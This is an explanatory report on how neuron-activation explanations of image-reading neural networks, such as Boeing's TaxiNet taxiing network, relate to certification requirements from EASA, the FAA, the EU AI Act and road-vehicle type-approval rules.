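# Explaining neural networks by their neuron activations for aviation and road-vehicle certification

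## Why certification has trouble with neural networks that read images

In certification, an aviation authority establishes that an aircraft, including its equipment and software, meets the applicable safety rules. Road vehicles go through a comparable process, which most countries call type approval. Both processes were developed for machines and programs that engineers specify in advance. With a neural network, by contrast, engineers choose the general structure, and a training procedure then uses examples to set its many internal numbers. A part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from written requirements, is called a learned component.

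Manufacturers want learned components mainly because these components are good at extracting information from camera images. Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes demonstrators for automated emergency operations and for reducing pilots' workload during taxi. Boeing (2025) reported tests with NASA of a system that steers an airplane from the gate to the runway while pilots monitor it. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Boeing also demonstrated machine-learning taxi systems in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to work out what the regulatory requirements for such systems should be.

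### A network that follows the centreline

TaxiNet, which recurs throughout research in this field, is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to follow the painted centreline of a taxiway or runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. TaxiNet takes one picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error. Cross-track error is the aircraft's distance in metres to the left or right of the centreline, and heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A hand-written controller turns both numbers into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats this process as a closed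 loop, since each estimate affects where the aircraft will be when the camera takes the next picture.

The word "error" in these names is easy to misread. Cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the line, not a mistake by the network. If the aircraft is 2 metres left of the line, a perfect network returns 2 metres. If the network returns 0.5 metres, it is wrong by 1.5 metres, and the controller will steer back too gently.

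The literature describes networks of very different sizes for this job. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers. *Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues from universities, NASA and Boeing, analyses a 24-layer version. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) introduced a tiny network for a simulated Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second. Its input pictures are shrunk to 8 by 16 grey values, partly to keep the network small enough for proof tools to handle.

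### Layers, neurons and activations

All of these are feed-forward networks: numbers travel in one direction, from input to output, through a series of layers. The input layer holds the picture. For the 24-layer network that means 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. The later layers do their computing in neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The best-known such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

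a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. A neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise. The 24-layer network uses a variant of ReLU that allows slightly negative activations, and Kadron and colleagues count neurons with negative activations as off too. Training adjusts the weights *w* and constants *b* until the outputs for labelled pictures are close to the labels. In the systems discussed here, the weights and constants stay fixed after training.

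The early layers of an image network are usually convolutional, which means that each neuron takes in only a small area of the picture. These neurons tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine their responses into larger shapes. The final layers are dense, which means that every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. In the 24-layer network, the last dense layers have 100, 50 and 10 neurons, followed by the two outputs. The network takes in 216,000 numbers, and anything in the picture that affects the steering has to pass through the ten neurons just before the outputs. That is the reason for looking for explanations near the output, where the layers carry in compact form what the rest of the network has extracted. However, any one of these ten neurons may not correspond to something a person could name.

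### What certification and type approval ask for

Airborne software is usually certified under DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which has a European equivalent, ED-12C. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA does the same for Europe in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A safety assessment first assigns the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where the effect would be minor, to E, where there would be none. The level determines which objectives the developers must satisfy. They then write high-level requirements, which describe what the software does at its boundary with the rest of the system, and refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough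 to program from, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Finally, they link requirements, code and tests in both directions. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, following the links forward exposes functions that were specified but never built, and following them backward exposes code that no requirement calls for.

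Road vehicles follow much the same discipline under a different legal process. Under type approval, which the European Union, Japan and many other countries use, a manufacturer presents a vehicle type to an approval authority. A technical service tests samples and examines documents, and the approval then covers every vehicle of that type. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. For electronics and software, the industry's common reference is ISO 26262, an international standard on hazards that arise when such systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the harm would be, how often the situation comes up and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the order used in aviation. Engineers then derive a safety goal from each hazard, system and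 software requirements from the goal, and code and tests from those requirements, again with links in both directions.

### Where the chain breaks

If a conventional program had to "estimate cross-track error to within 1 metre in daylight", an engineer could point to the routine that finds the painted line and the formula that converts pixels into metres. A trained network has no separate routine or formula for these steps. Its weights produce the estimate jointly, and nobody wrote any individual weight to meet a requirement.

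In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that the intended behaviour emerges from the training data without anyone having written it as "shall" statements. They add that people cannot interpret the weights, so there is little to attach a trace link to. EASA's *Concept Paper*, its guidance for machine-learning applications, likewise calls existing development assurance methods "not adapted" to learning processes. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described learned behaviour as hard to capture fully by passing requirements down from system to component.

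An authority can repeat any test on a neural network, but it can't find out which requirement a given weight serves. Once its weights are frozen, a network gives the same answer to the same picture, apart from small discrepancies that can appear when engineers move it from the training computers to the avionics. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore mistaken when it argues that tracing fails because networks are not deterministic. It also quotes an earlier EASA report that describes the problem more accurately: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

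Structural coverage, the other standard check of a program's internals, also fails for neural networks. In ordinary software, engineers record which statements and branches their tests run. A branch that no test reaches points to a missing test or to code without a purpose. A network runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The closest equivalent to a branch is a neuron switching between on and off. Even the tiny taxiing network has 32 ReLU neurons, which allow up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off. Tests will not cover them all, and most may never occur.

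How much this matters depends on how critical the software is. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that detects runway signs and considered three uses for it: reading signs aloud to a pilot (level D), braking automatically at a "do not enter" sign (level C), and guiding an aircraft without a pilot (level B or A). For level D, they met the DO-178C development and verification objectives within the scope of their study. They treated the written requirements and the training images together as the high-level requirements, and sorted the test images into folders by the requirement each one tested. From level C upward, they had trouble with low-level requirements and structural coverage. The boundary makes sense because the authority mostly judges level D software from the outside, while at higher levels it wants to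 know what is inside. At level D, the FAA circular does not even count the source code as part of the approved design.

### What held-out images cannot reveal

If nobody can trace the network, engineers can still test it. They set some labelled pictures aside before training and measure the network's error on them afterwards. A low error on these held-out pictures shows that the network has not simply memorised its training pictures.

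Testing alone is not enough for aviation, partly because of the amount required. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes the general point that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. The target for transport aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Showing this by observation alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure.

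Testing on more pictures of the same kind would also not show whether a network relies on a coincidence in those pictures. Imagine two networks trained on pictures from one airport. The first locates the painted line. The second relies on the edge of the grass, which at this airport always runs at the same distance from the line. Held-out pictures from the same airport contain the same coincidence, so both networks score equally well, and their results differ only when the aircraft lands somewhere with a wider taxiway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) make this problem central to their case for looking inside networks, arguing that test data alone cannot readily distinguish a model with a sound mechanism from one that relies on a spurious correlation.

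Fremont and colleagues tested an early version of TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated taxi runs, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

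Some of the causes were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning and a crossing runway that interrupted the markings. But TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, when the line was easy to see. Comparing images from different hours, Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. To find this cause, they needed both a correct hunch and a simulator that could remove shadows. Testing on a held-out set of morning images would not have revealed the problem.

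### Kinds of explanation

An explanation method is a way to look for such dependences without first having to suspect a particular one. A local explanation addresses why the network gave a certain output, such as 0.5 metres, for one picture. A global explanation applies to a whole class of pictures, including ones not yet taken. Certification eventually needs global explanations, because an approval covers future flights.

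Explanations also differ in whether anyone can show them to be wrong. The most familiar method is the heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. One common version, GradCAM++, calculates how sensitive an output is to the features in the last convolutional layer and projects the result back onto the image. In one example from EASA, the developers of a landing system used heat maps to check whether it relied on the wrong things, such as objects beside the runway. But a heat map is a heuristic for where to look, and it doesn't provide a testable statement about what the network will do. It can also be uninformative, as when Kadron and colleagues computed one for the cross-track output and most of the image was highlighted. They attributed this to the type of output, because a larger number for a category means stronger support for that category, but a larger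 distance isn't more correct.

An activation rule states that whenever certain neurons meet given conditions (the precondition), the output has a given property (the postcondition). A toy network shows why this is easier to check. Let L and R be the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, and let the network have two neurons, N₀ = max(0, L − R) and N₁ = max(0, R − L), and two outputs, y₀ = 3N₀ + N₁ and y₁ = 2N₁. One rule for this network is "if N₀ is off and N₁ is on, then y₁ is greater than y₀". When N₀ is off, y₀ equals N₁ and y₁ equals 2N₁. When N₁ is also on, it is positive, so y₁ is larger. This proves the rule for every possible picture without testing any images. If the rule were false, one counterexample would be enough to disprove it. For a real network, the arithmetic is far heavier and often infeasible, but people can still count how often a rule holds on new data.

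Methods that can be checked rigorously don't always cover many pictures. For example, a proof that small changes to the pixels of one picture cannot shift the output by more than half a metre applies only to that picture. Averaging heat maps over hundreds of pictures is meant to give a more general explanation, but it is a heuristic. Rules are hard to interpret, because an engineer can't tell from "neuron 53 is off" whether the rule concerns shadows or painted lines. Kadron and colleagues therefore drew heat maps for the neurons named in a rule, instead of for the network's output, to suggest what the rule was about.

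## What aviation authorities ask to have explained

The most detailed public list of what an aviation authority wants explained is in Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking on AI, bases the coming European rules on Issue 2. EASA does not present the paper as definitive guidance, and an applicant (the company seeking approval) who follows it is not guaranteed a certificate. But EASA has reported applying its early concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a single design when existing rules do not cover a novel feature.

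### What an applicant settles first

Explanation comes fairly late in the process. The applicant first describes the system and its users, then classifies the system in two ways. The AI level depends on how people and the system share authority. At Level 1, a person decides and acts with the system's help. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority. The safety assessment also determines the system's assurance level. In airworthiness, this uses the usual scale, which starts at A for the most critical functions.

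For networks trained on labelled examples, as TaxiNet was, EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no level A or B items. For networks trained without labels, it will accept nothing above level D. Dmitriev and colleagues considered three uses for their runway-sign network. Reading signs aloud (level D) and automatic braking (level C) would fall within these limits, but guiding an aircraft without a pilot would not.

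Learning assurance comes next. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it was not trained on, and be robust. Much of this work concerns the data, for example checking whether the training pictures represent the whole operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the component is meant to work.

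EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explanation and says that without the confidence it provides, "AI explainability is impractical". EASA does not argue the point at length, but one practical reason to agree is that developers will retrain a network that still fails often on held-out pictures. Retraining changes the weights, so any explanation that depended on the old weights has to be redone.

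EASA also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, and it concedes that the learning assurance process "may not necessarily provide sufficient level of transparency on the inner design" of a model, particularly a neural network. An applicant could therefore complete every planned activity on data, training and testing and still not know why the network produces its outputs. Development explainability, meaning explanation for engineers, authorities and accident investigators, is supposed to narrow this gap in understanding.

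One part of EASA's framework, AI safety risk mitigation, assumes that applicants cannot always open the "AI black box" and must then deal with the remaining risk by other means. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, that would exclude a network like TaxiNet however well it performed, whereas EASA's approach could still allow it a modest role with enough safeguards.

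### Who needs an explanation, and why

Issue 2 contains nine objectives for development explainability, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who will need an explanation at some point in the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. For an automated taxiing system, the list might include the engineers who retrain the network, the certification specialists who assess it, and an investigator reconstructing a runway excursion. Their expertise matters because a table of neuron thresholds may be useful to an engineer but meaningless to an investigator with no training in machine learning.

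Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of these groups needs. EASA expects the explanations to serve at least these goals:

- strengthening the link between input and output
- detecting bias that remains in the model after training
- supporting the absence of unintended behaviour

EASA doesn't precisely define the input-output link in the objective, but elsewhere in the paper it lists establishing "causal relationships between the input and the output" as one reason for wanting explanations. This could require experiments like those on TaxiNet, whose errors correlated with the time of day. Fremont and colleagues needed simulator runs without shadows to establish that the aircraft's shadow was the cause.

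Bias here includes any systematic error. For example, a network is biased if it consistently underestimates the aircraft's distance from the line when grass borders the taxiway. This bias may not be noticeable in its average error if most test pictures show concrete.

Ruling out unintended behaviour is the most demanding of these goals, because the applicant has to support a claim that something does not exist. Trace links and structural coverage cannot support this claim for a neural network as they do for conventional software, so the applicant has to rely partly on explanation. No number of heat maps can establish that a network never does something. An activation rule can support a wider claim, for instance that whenever two particular neurons are off, the estimate is within a metre of the truth. Even if proved, this rule would apply only to pictures that turn those two neurons off, and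 unintended behaviour could still occur on the rest.

### By which methods

The applicant must state what it is explaining before it chooses a method. EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole trained model from explanations of a single output, which correspond to the global and local explanations described earlier. Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents methods of one or both kinds that meet the needs it set out under EXP-02.

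For image networks, EASA gives examples from a 2021 report with the company Daedalean. The methods for explaining the model as a whole are filter visualisation, which displays the patterns that convolutional neurons respond to; generative methods, which synthesise pictures to study what the network has learned; and a search for the inputs that activate a chosen neuron most. The methods for explaining single outputs are saliency maps (the heat maps of the previous section); displays of the activations that one picture produces; and local approximation, in which engineers fit a much simpler model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to one picture.

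Activation rules are not on this list. The closest entries are displays of activations and the search for maximally activating inputs, which both start from the same internal numbers as the rules. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects them to change with research and standardisation, so EXP-03 does not prevent an applicant from proposing rules.

The objective gives less guidance on how good an explanation has to be. EASA sets no minimum precision for a rule and no test for a heat map, and none of the nine objectives is specifically about showing that a development explanation is true. But its general definition calls for "understandable, reliable, and relevant information", so an applicant can expect questions about reliability. The applicant will have to propose its own measure and persuade the authority to accept it.

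The tool that produces the explanation may also need scrutiny. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that AI-based tools may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is trustworthy, if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Without that check, anyone who relies on an output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. Some programs that search for activation rules are machine-learning programs, so an applicant who uses one has a reason to check the resulting rules with a separate tool.

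### Confidence and monitoring

Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern what the system must do in operation. They are less obviously about explanation, but EASA puts them under the same heading because engineers and investigators need to know when the component was working outside the conditions covered by evidence.

EXP-04 requires the system to indicate the level of confidence in the learned component's output, based on actual measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. TaxiNet has no such output. An estimate of 0.5 metres looks the same whether the painted line is visible or covered by snow, so the designers would have to add a confidence measure.

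The next three objectives each require a monitor:

| Objective | What the system must monitor | Example for a taxiing network |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Whether inputs stay within the ODD, in range and in distribution | The sun is lower than in any approved condition |
| EXP-06 | Whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | The estimate jumps by 3 metres between two pictures taken moments apart |
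| EXP-07 | Whether confidence stays at the specified level | Confidence drops as the aircraft crosses another runway's markings |

In EXP-05, "range" and "distribution" are different conditions. Suppose engineers measured a network's performance on pictures spread evenly over the year, and an operator then uses it mainly on winter mornings. Every picture may be within the approved range of sun angles, but the mix has changed, so the measured average error may no longer apply. A monitor can check the range on each picture, but it usually needs many pictures to detect a change in the mix.

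EXP-06 is difficult because the aircraft's true position is normally unknown in operation. If the aircraft had a reliable independent measurement of its distance from the centreline, it would have less need for the network. A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as a position estimate that is beyond the edge of the pavement or one that changes too fast for an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second.

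TaxiNet's shadow problem shows why checking operating conditions is not enough. A clear afternoon would be inside almost any sensible ODD for taxiing, so a monitor checking the time and weather against it would have raised no alarm. A confidence measure might have caught the failure, but only if confidence fell when the shadow appeared, and networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence. Monitoring the network's internal activations could therefore help, although EASA doesn't require any particular monitor design.

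EXP-08 then connects monitoring to the evidence kept after a flight, by making the results of these three monitors part of the recorded data.

### What the system must record

Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user. EASA expects the operator to use the data to manage the safety of its own flights, the applicant to look for signs that conditions in service are drifting away from the ODD it assumed, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Only the investigators' data needs a crash-protected recorder, and one recording system may serve more than one purpose.

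EASA describes data recording in more detail than the explanation methods. Recording should start automatically before or when the system starts operating and continue until the system stops. For safety monitoring, the data must be enough to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around it, and to follow trends over longer periods. For accident investigation, the data must also show when communication or cooperation between the system and the user broke down. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and hold its data for a long time without power, and investigators need tools that convert the data into a human-readable form.

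Recording every input to a camera system takes a lot of space. An hour of uncompressed TaxiNet pictures would take about 7.8 gigabytes, at ten pictures a second and one byte for each of the 216,000 values in a picture. Recording ten neuron activations per picture would take a tiny fraction of that, but EASA's wording concerns inputs and outputs, and investigators can't reconstruct a scene from ten activations.

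EASA doesn't ask applicants to record activations. If the network is frozen, investigators can usually recalculate them by running the recorded pictures through it again. They would need the exact version that was flying and preferably the same kind of processor, since small numerical differences can appear between machines.

### When the component changes

Issue 2 also sets out which explainability work an applicant must repeat when it reuses an existing component. EASA expects the list of stakeholders and their needs (EXP-01 and EXP-02) to need new work only when the component gets a new application. The explanation methods (EXP-03) need another review for a new application, a new installation where the ODD limits may differ, or a changed development environment. The applicant must repeat the work on confidence, monitoring and recording in all these cases, and also when the network moves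 to a new computing platform.

For a new platform, EASA expects no change to the work under EXP-03. That is reasonable for a broad description of what a network has learned, but less safe for activation rules with exact thresholds. If a rule applies when a neuron exceeds 0.40 and many pictures produce values around 0.4001, a slight difference in arithmetic could change which pictures the rule covers. An applicant using such rules would be wise to recheck them on the new hardware, although Issue 2 does not require it.

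### Explanations for the pilot or controller

Operational explainability is for people who use the system while it is working, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA covers it in ten further objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19. How much explanation these users need depends mainly on the AI level. Development explainability applies at every AI level, but EASA expects the amount to depend mainly on how critical the function is.

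| AI level | Example | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that helps the crew spot traffic | Nothing beyond existing display design rules |
| 1B | An assistant that proposes a diversion airport | Enough to decide whether to follow the proposal |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for approach | Enough to cooperate, without overloading the user |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a shared plan |
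| 3A | Several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | None, as there is no user |

According to the last row, a fully autonomous aircraft would need development explanation but no operational explanation. With nobody watching, the engineers' understanding before approval and the recordings afterwards would matter more.

An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a pilot. EASA wants users to receive a clear and relevant explanation, in as much detail as suits the task and their experience, and to be able to ask for more. A system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew before doing so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency that leaves no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a kind of latent explanation,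 since it helps them work out why the system is doing something.

EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation given to the user is valid. The development objectives lack this explicit requirement, although EASA suggests no means of compliance for EXP-17. The requirement is important because a plausible but false explanation could persuade a pilot to trust a bad output. EASA doesn't treat greater trust as the measure of success. It points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust in the system, and shouldn't.

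Monitors involve both kinds of explanation. EXP-18 requires training and procedures for what users should do when a monitor reports that the inputs have left the ODD or that confidence is low, and EXP-19 requires the system to warn users of unsafe conditions in time to act. A pilot can't use the information that neuron 53 is off, but an alarm based on that neuron could be useful if the crew receives it as "do not rely on automatic steering" and knows what to do next.

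### From guidance to European rules

EASA has been turning this guidance into regulation since 2025. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft rule change for consultation. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for use across aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal applies to systems that help people or share work with them, and its general standards cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal that will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

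EASA told Halldale that the proposed framework still addresses explainability, alongside technical robustness and human oversight. It described operational explainability as key to users understanding a system's limits and intervening safely. The agency also said that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. This ban matters for activation rules because a rule that engineers had checked before approval might no longer hold if the network could adjust its weights during flight.

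Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show that EASA moved a question about people's interaction with AI from the ethics assessment to the explainability objectives. This change adds to the explanation meant for users and has little effect on what engineers must find out about the network.

While the NPA was moving forward, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap.

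*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, reports that EASA keeps the division between development and operational explainability. It also describes changes that could affect how much explanation an applicant must supply. EASA now treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred within conditions the system was approved to handle. This makes the ODD and the monitors that guard its limits more important. The proxy does not answer the question that development explainability is meant to address, since a network can produce a wrong output for a bad reason in approved conditions, as TaxiNet did.

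The essay also describes a new "net safety benefit", under which EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. In Issue 2, the agency ruled out reducing assurance levels for items inside learned components. Since the amount of development explanation EASA wants depends largely on criticality, a lower level could also mean that applicants have less to explain.

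In 2024, EASA's Issue 2 defined explainability as the capability to inform people about how a system produces its results. EASA's September 2026 conference paper uses broader wording, describing "transparency and explainability" as information for understanding a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could supply much of this information without looking inside the network. However, the newer wording comes from a short summary for other countries' authorities, so it is weak evidence that EASA has lost interest in how networks work internally.

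Anyone preparing a file during this transition should state which document each objective number comes from. The EXP numbers here come from Issue 2, and later texts may organize the same material differently.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. These requirements bind the suppliers of many products directly, but the Act works indirectly in sectors with their own approval systems, such as aviation. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Section 2 requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components.

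An aircraft manufacturer will therefore find these requirements in aviation rules and deal with EASA, rather than go through a separate AI Act assessment. In its terms of reference, EASA presents the rulemaking as its response to Section 2. The rulemaking starts with the domains that Article 108 identifies and then extends to others, such as aerodromes.

The Act offers limited guidance on how to explain a network's inner workings. Its transparency article is mainly about enabling the organisation that uses a system to interpret the output and use it properly, which is closer to operational explainability. EASA's guidance sets the more technical demands, such as detecting residual bias in a trained model and choosing methods at the level of the model.

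The EU changed parts of the AI Act in 2026. New rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk regime in May. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules instead. This moves machinery closer to the arrangement aviation already had.

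Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The gap is less serious in aviation, because no manufacturer can put a learned component into a certified aircraft without approval under existing safety rules, and EASA can attach special conditions to that approval. The AI Act's requirements will reach aviation applicants through EASA's rulemaking, so the dates of that rulemaking are the ones that matter to them.

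### The FAA's approach

The FAA has published much less about explanation. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but has no counterpart to EASA's numbered explainability objectives. The agency intends to work within the existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses, and draw on industry standards. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. It also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and operate a system. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described the guidance from both agencies as initial.

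When a project's design raises a question that existing rules or guidance do not settle, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record the question, their positions and the eventual resolution. This lets the FAA tailor its demands to the design, so it can ask different questions about a network that reads signs aloud to a pilot than about one that steers. However, issue papers often contain proprietary information and stay between the FAA and the applicant, so a second company with a similar network may not find out what explanation the first one had to provide.

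EASA also negotiates project by project, but an applicant in Europe can read Issue 2 beforehand and predict many of the questions. An applicant in the United States has to ask the certification team early on what it will want. A file organised around EXP-01 to EXP-09 would be sensible to bring to that conversation, though the FAA doesn't have to accept EASA's categories.

### The industry standard and the place of activation rules

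Both agencies expect help from a joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It sets out a process for developing and approving safety-related aviation products that contain machine learning. Its first edition focuses on models that developers train on labelled data and freeze before use. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* listed ED-324 as in development, with publication planned for December 2026.

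The standard could matter a great deal for explanation, because EASA says in Issue 2 that it will draw partly on this committee's work to complete its anticipated means of compliance. EXP-03 currently comes with a list of example methods but no agreed way to judge their results. If the agencies recognise the finished standard as they recognised DO-178C, applicants would have a common process to follow instead of arguing each step separately. A process standard may still leave the choice of explanation method to the applicant.

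So far, no authority has publicly named activation rules as a way to meet its requirements. Issue 2 doesn't include them among its methods, and EASA's public summaries of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 name no explanation methods. The AI Act and the FAA's roadmap don't prescribe any either. An applicant who wants credit for activation rules will have to propose them, state which of the EXP-02 goals they serve, and show the authority how often the rules hold and on which pictures.

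## What road-vehicle and rail authorities ask to have explained

EU rules on fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to explain what the driving system does, how it avoids hazards and, after an event such as emergency braking, why it happened. These explanations concern the vehicle and its functions, whereas EASA's objectives address the trained model directly. Car makers largely decide for themselves whether looking inside a network would strengthen their case.

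### Who approves an automated vehicle

Many national vehicle rules start at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called WP.29, a body of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, drafts the technical texts. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a parallel 1998 agreement, whose Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) have no effect in a country until it writes them into its own law.

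In June 2026, WP.29 adopted its first rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 for the 1958 countries and GTR No. 26 for the 1998 ones. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the 1958 countries six months to object to the Regulation. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

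*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a fixed route between hubs, or into a parking space. Manufacturers could initially register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added the safety requirements needed to lift that limit for automated parking.

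| Where | Who judges safety before sale | Main text on automated driving | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority and its technical service | Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding |
| Countries applying UN Regulations | An approval authority | UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force |
| United States | The manufacturer | Federal safety standards | Binding, but GTR No. 26 is not |
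| Great Britain | The government, which also authorises vehicles as self-driving | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding, with detailed rules to follow |

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues documents on vehicle regulation, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### What EU law requires a manufacturer to explain

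The Commission's 2022 regulation calls the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system (ADS). To get one approved, a manufacturer must submit documents that explain its functions, control strategies and safety concept. Three of the required items could involve a learned component:

- a list of every input and sensed variable, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour"
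- an outline of the software architecture, the design methods and tools, and evidence of how the developers determined "the realisation of the ADS logic"
- a hazard analysis that covers the decision-making process and situations in which the system misunderstands its surroundings

How much this reveals about a network depends on what counts as a variable. If every pixel value counts, nobody could comply. TaxiNet's pictures contain 216,000 numbers, and an engineer couldn't usefully describe the effect of any single one. If "variable" means something like the distance to the car ahead, compliance is easy, but the description leaves out how a network turned the picture into that distance. An authority would probably accept the distance, because the regulation divides the system only into "units", which it treats as single entities, and a camera with its built-in network could be one unit. The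 manufacturer would then outline what the unit does and which signals it exchanges with others.

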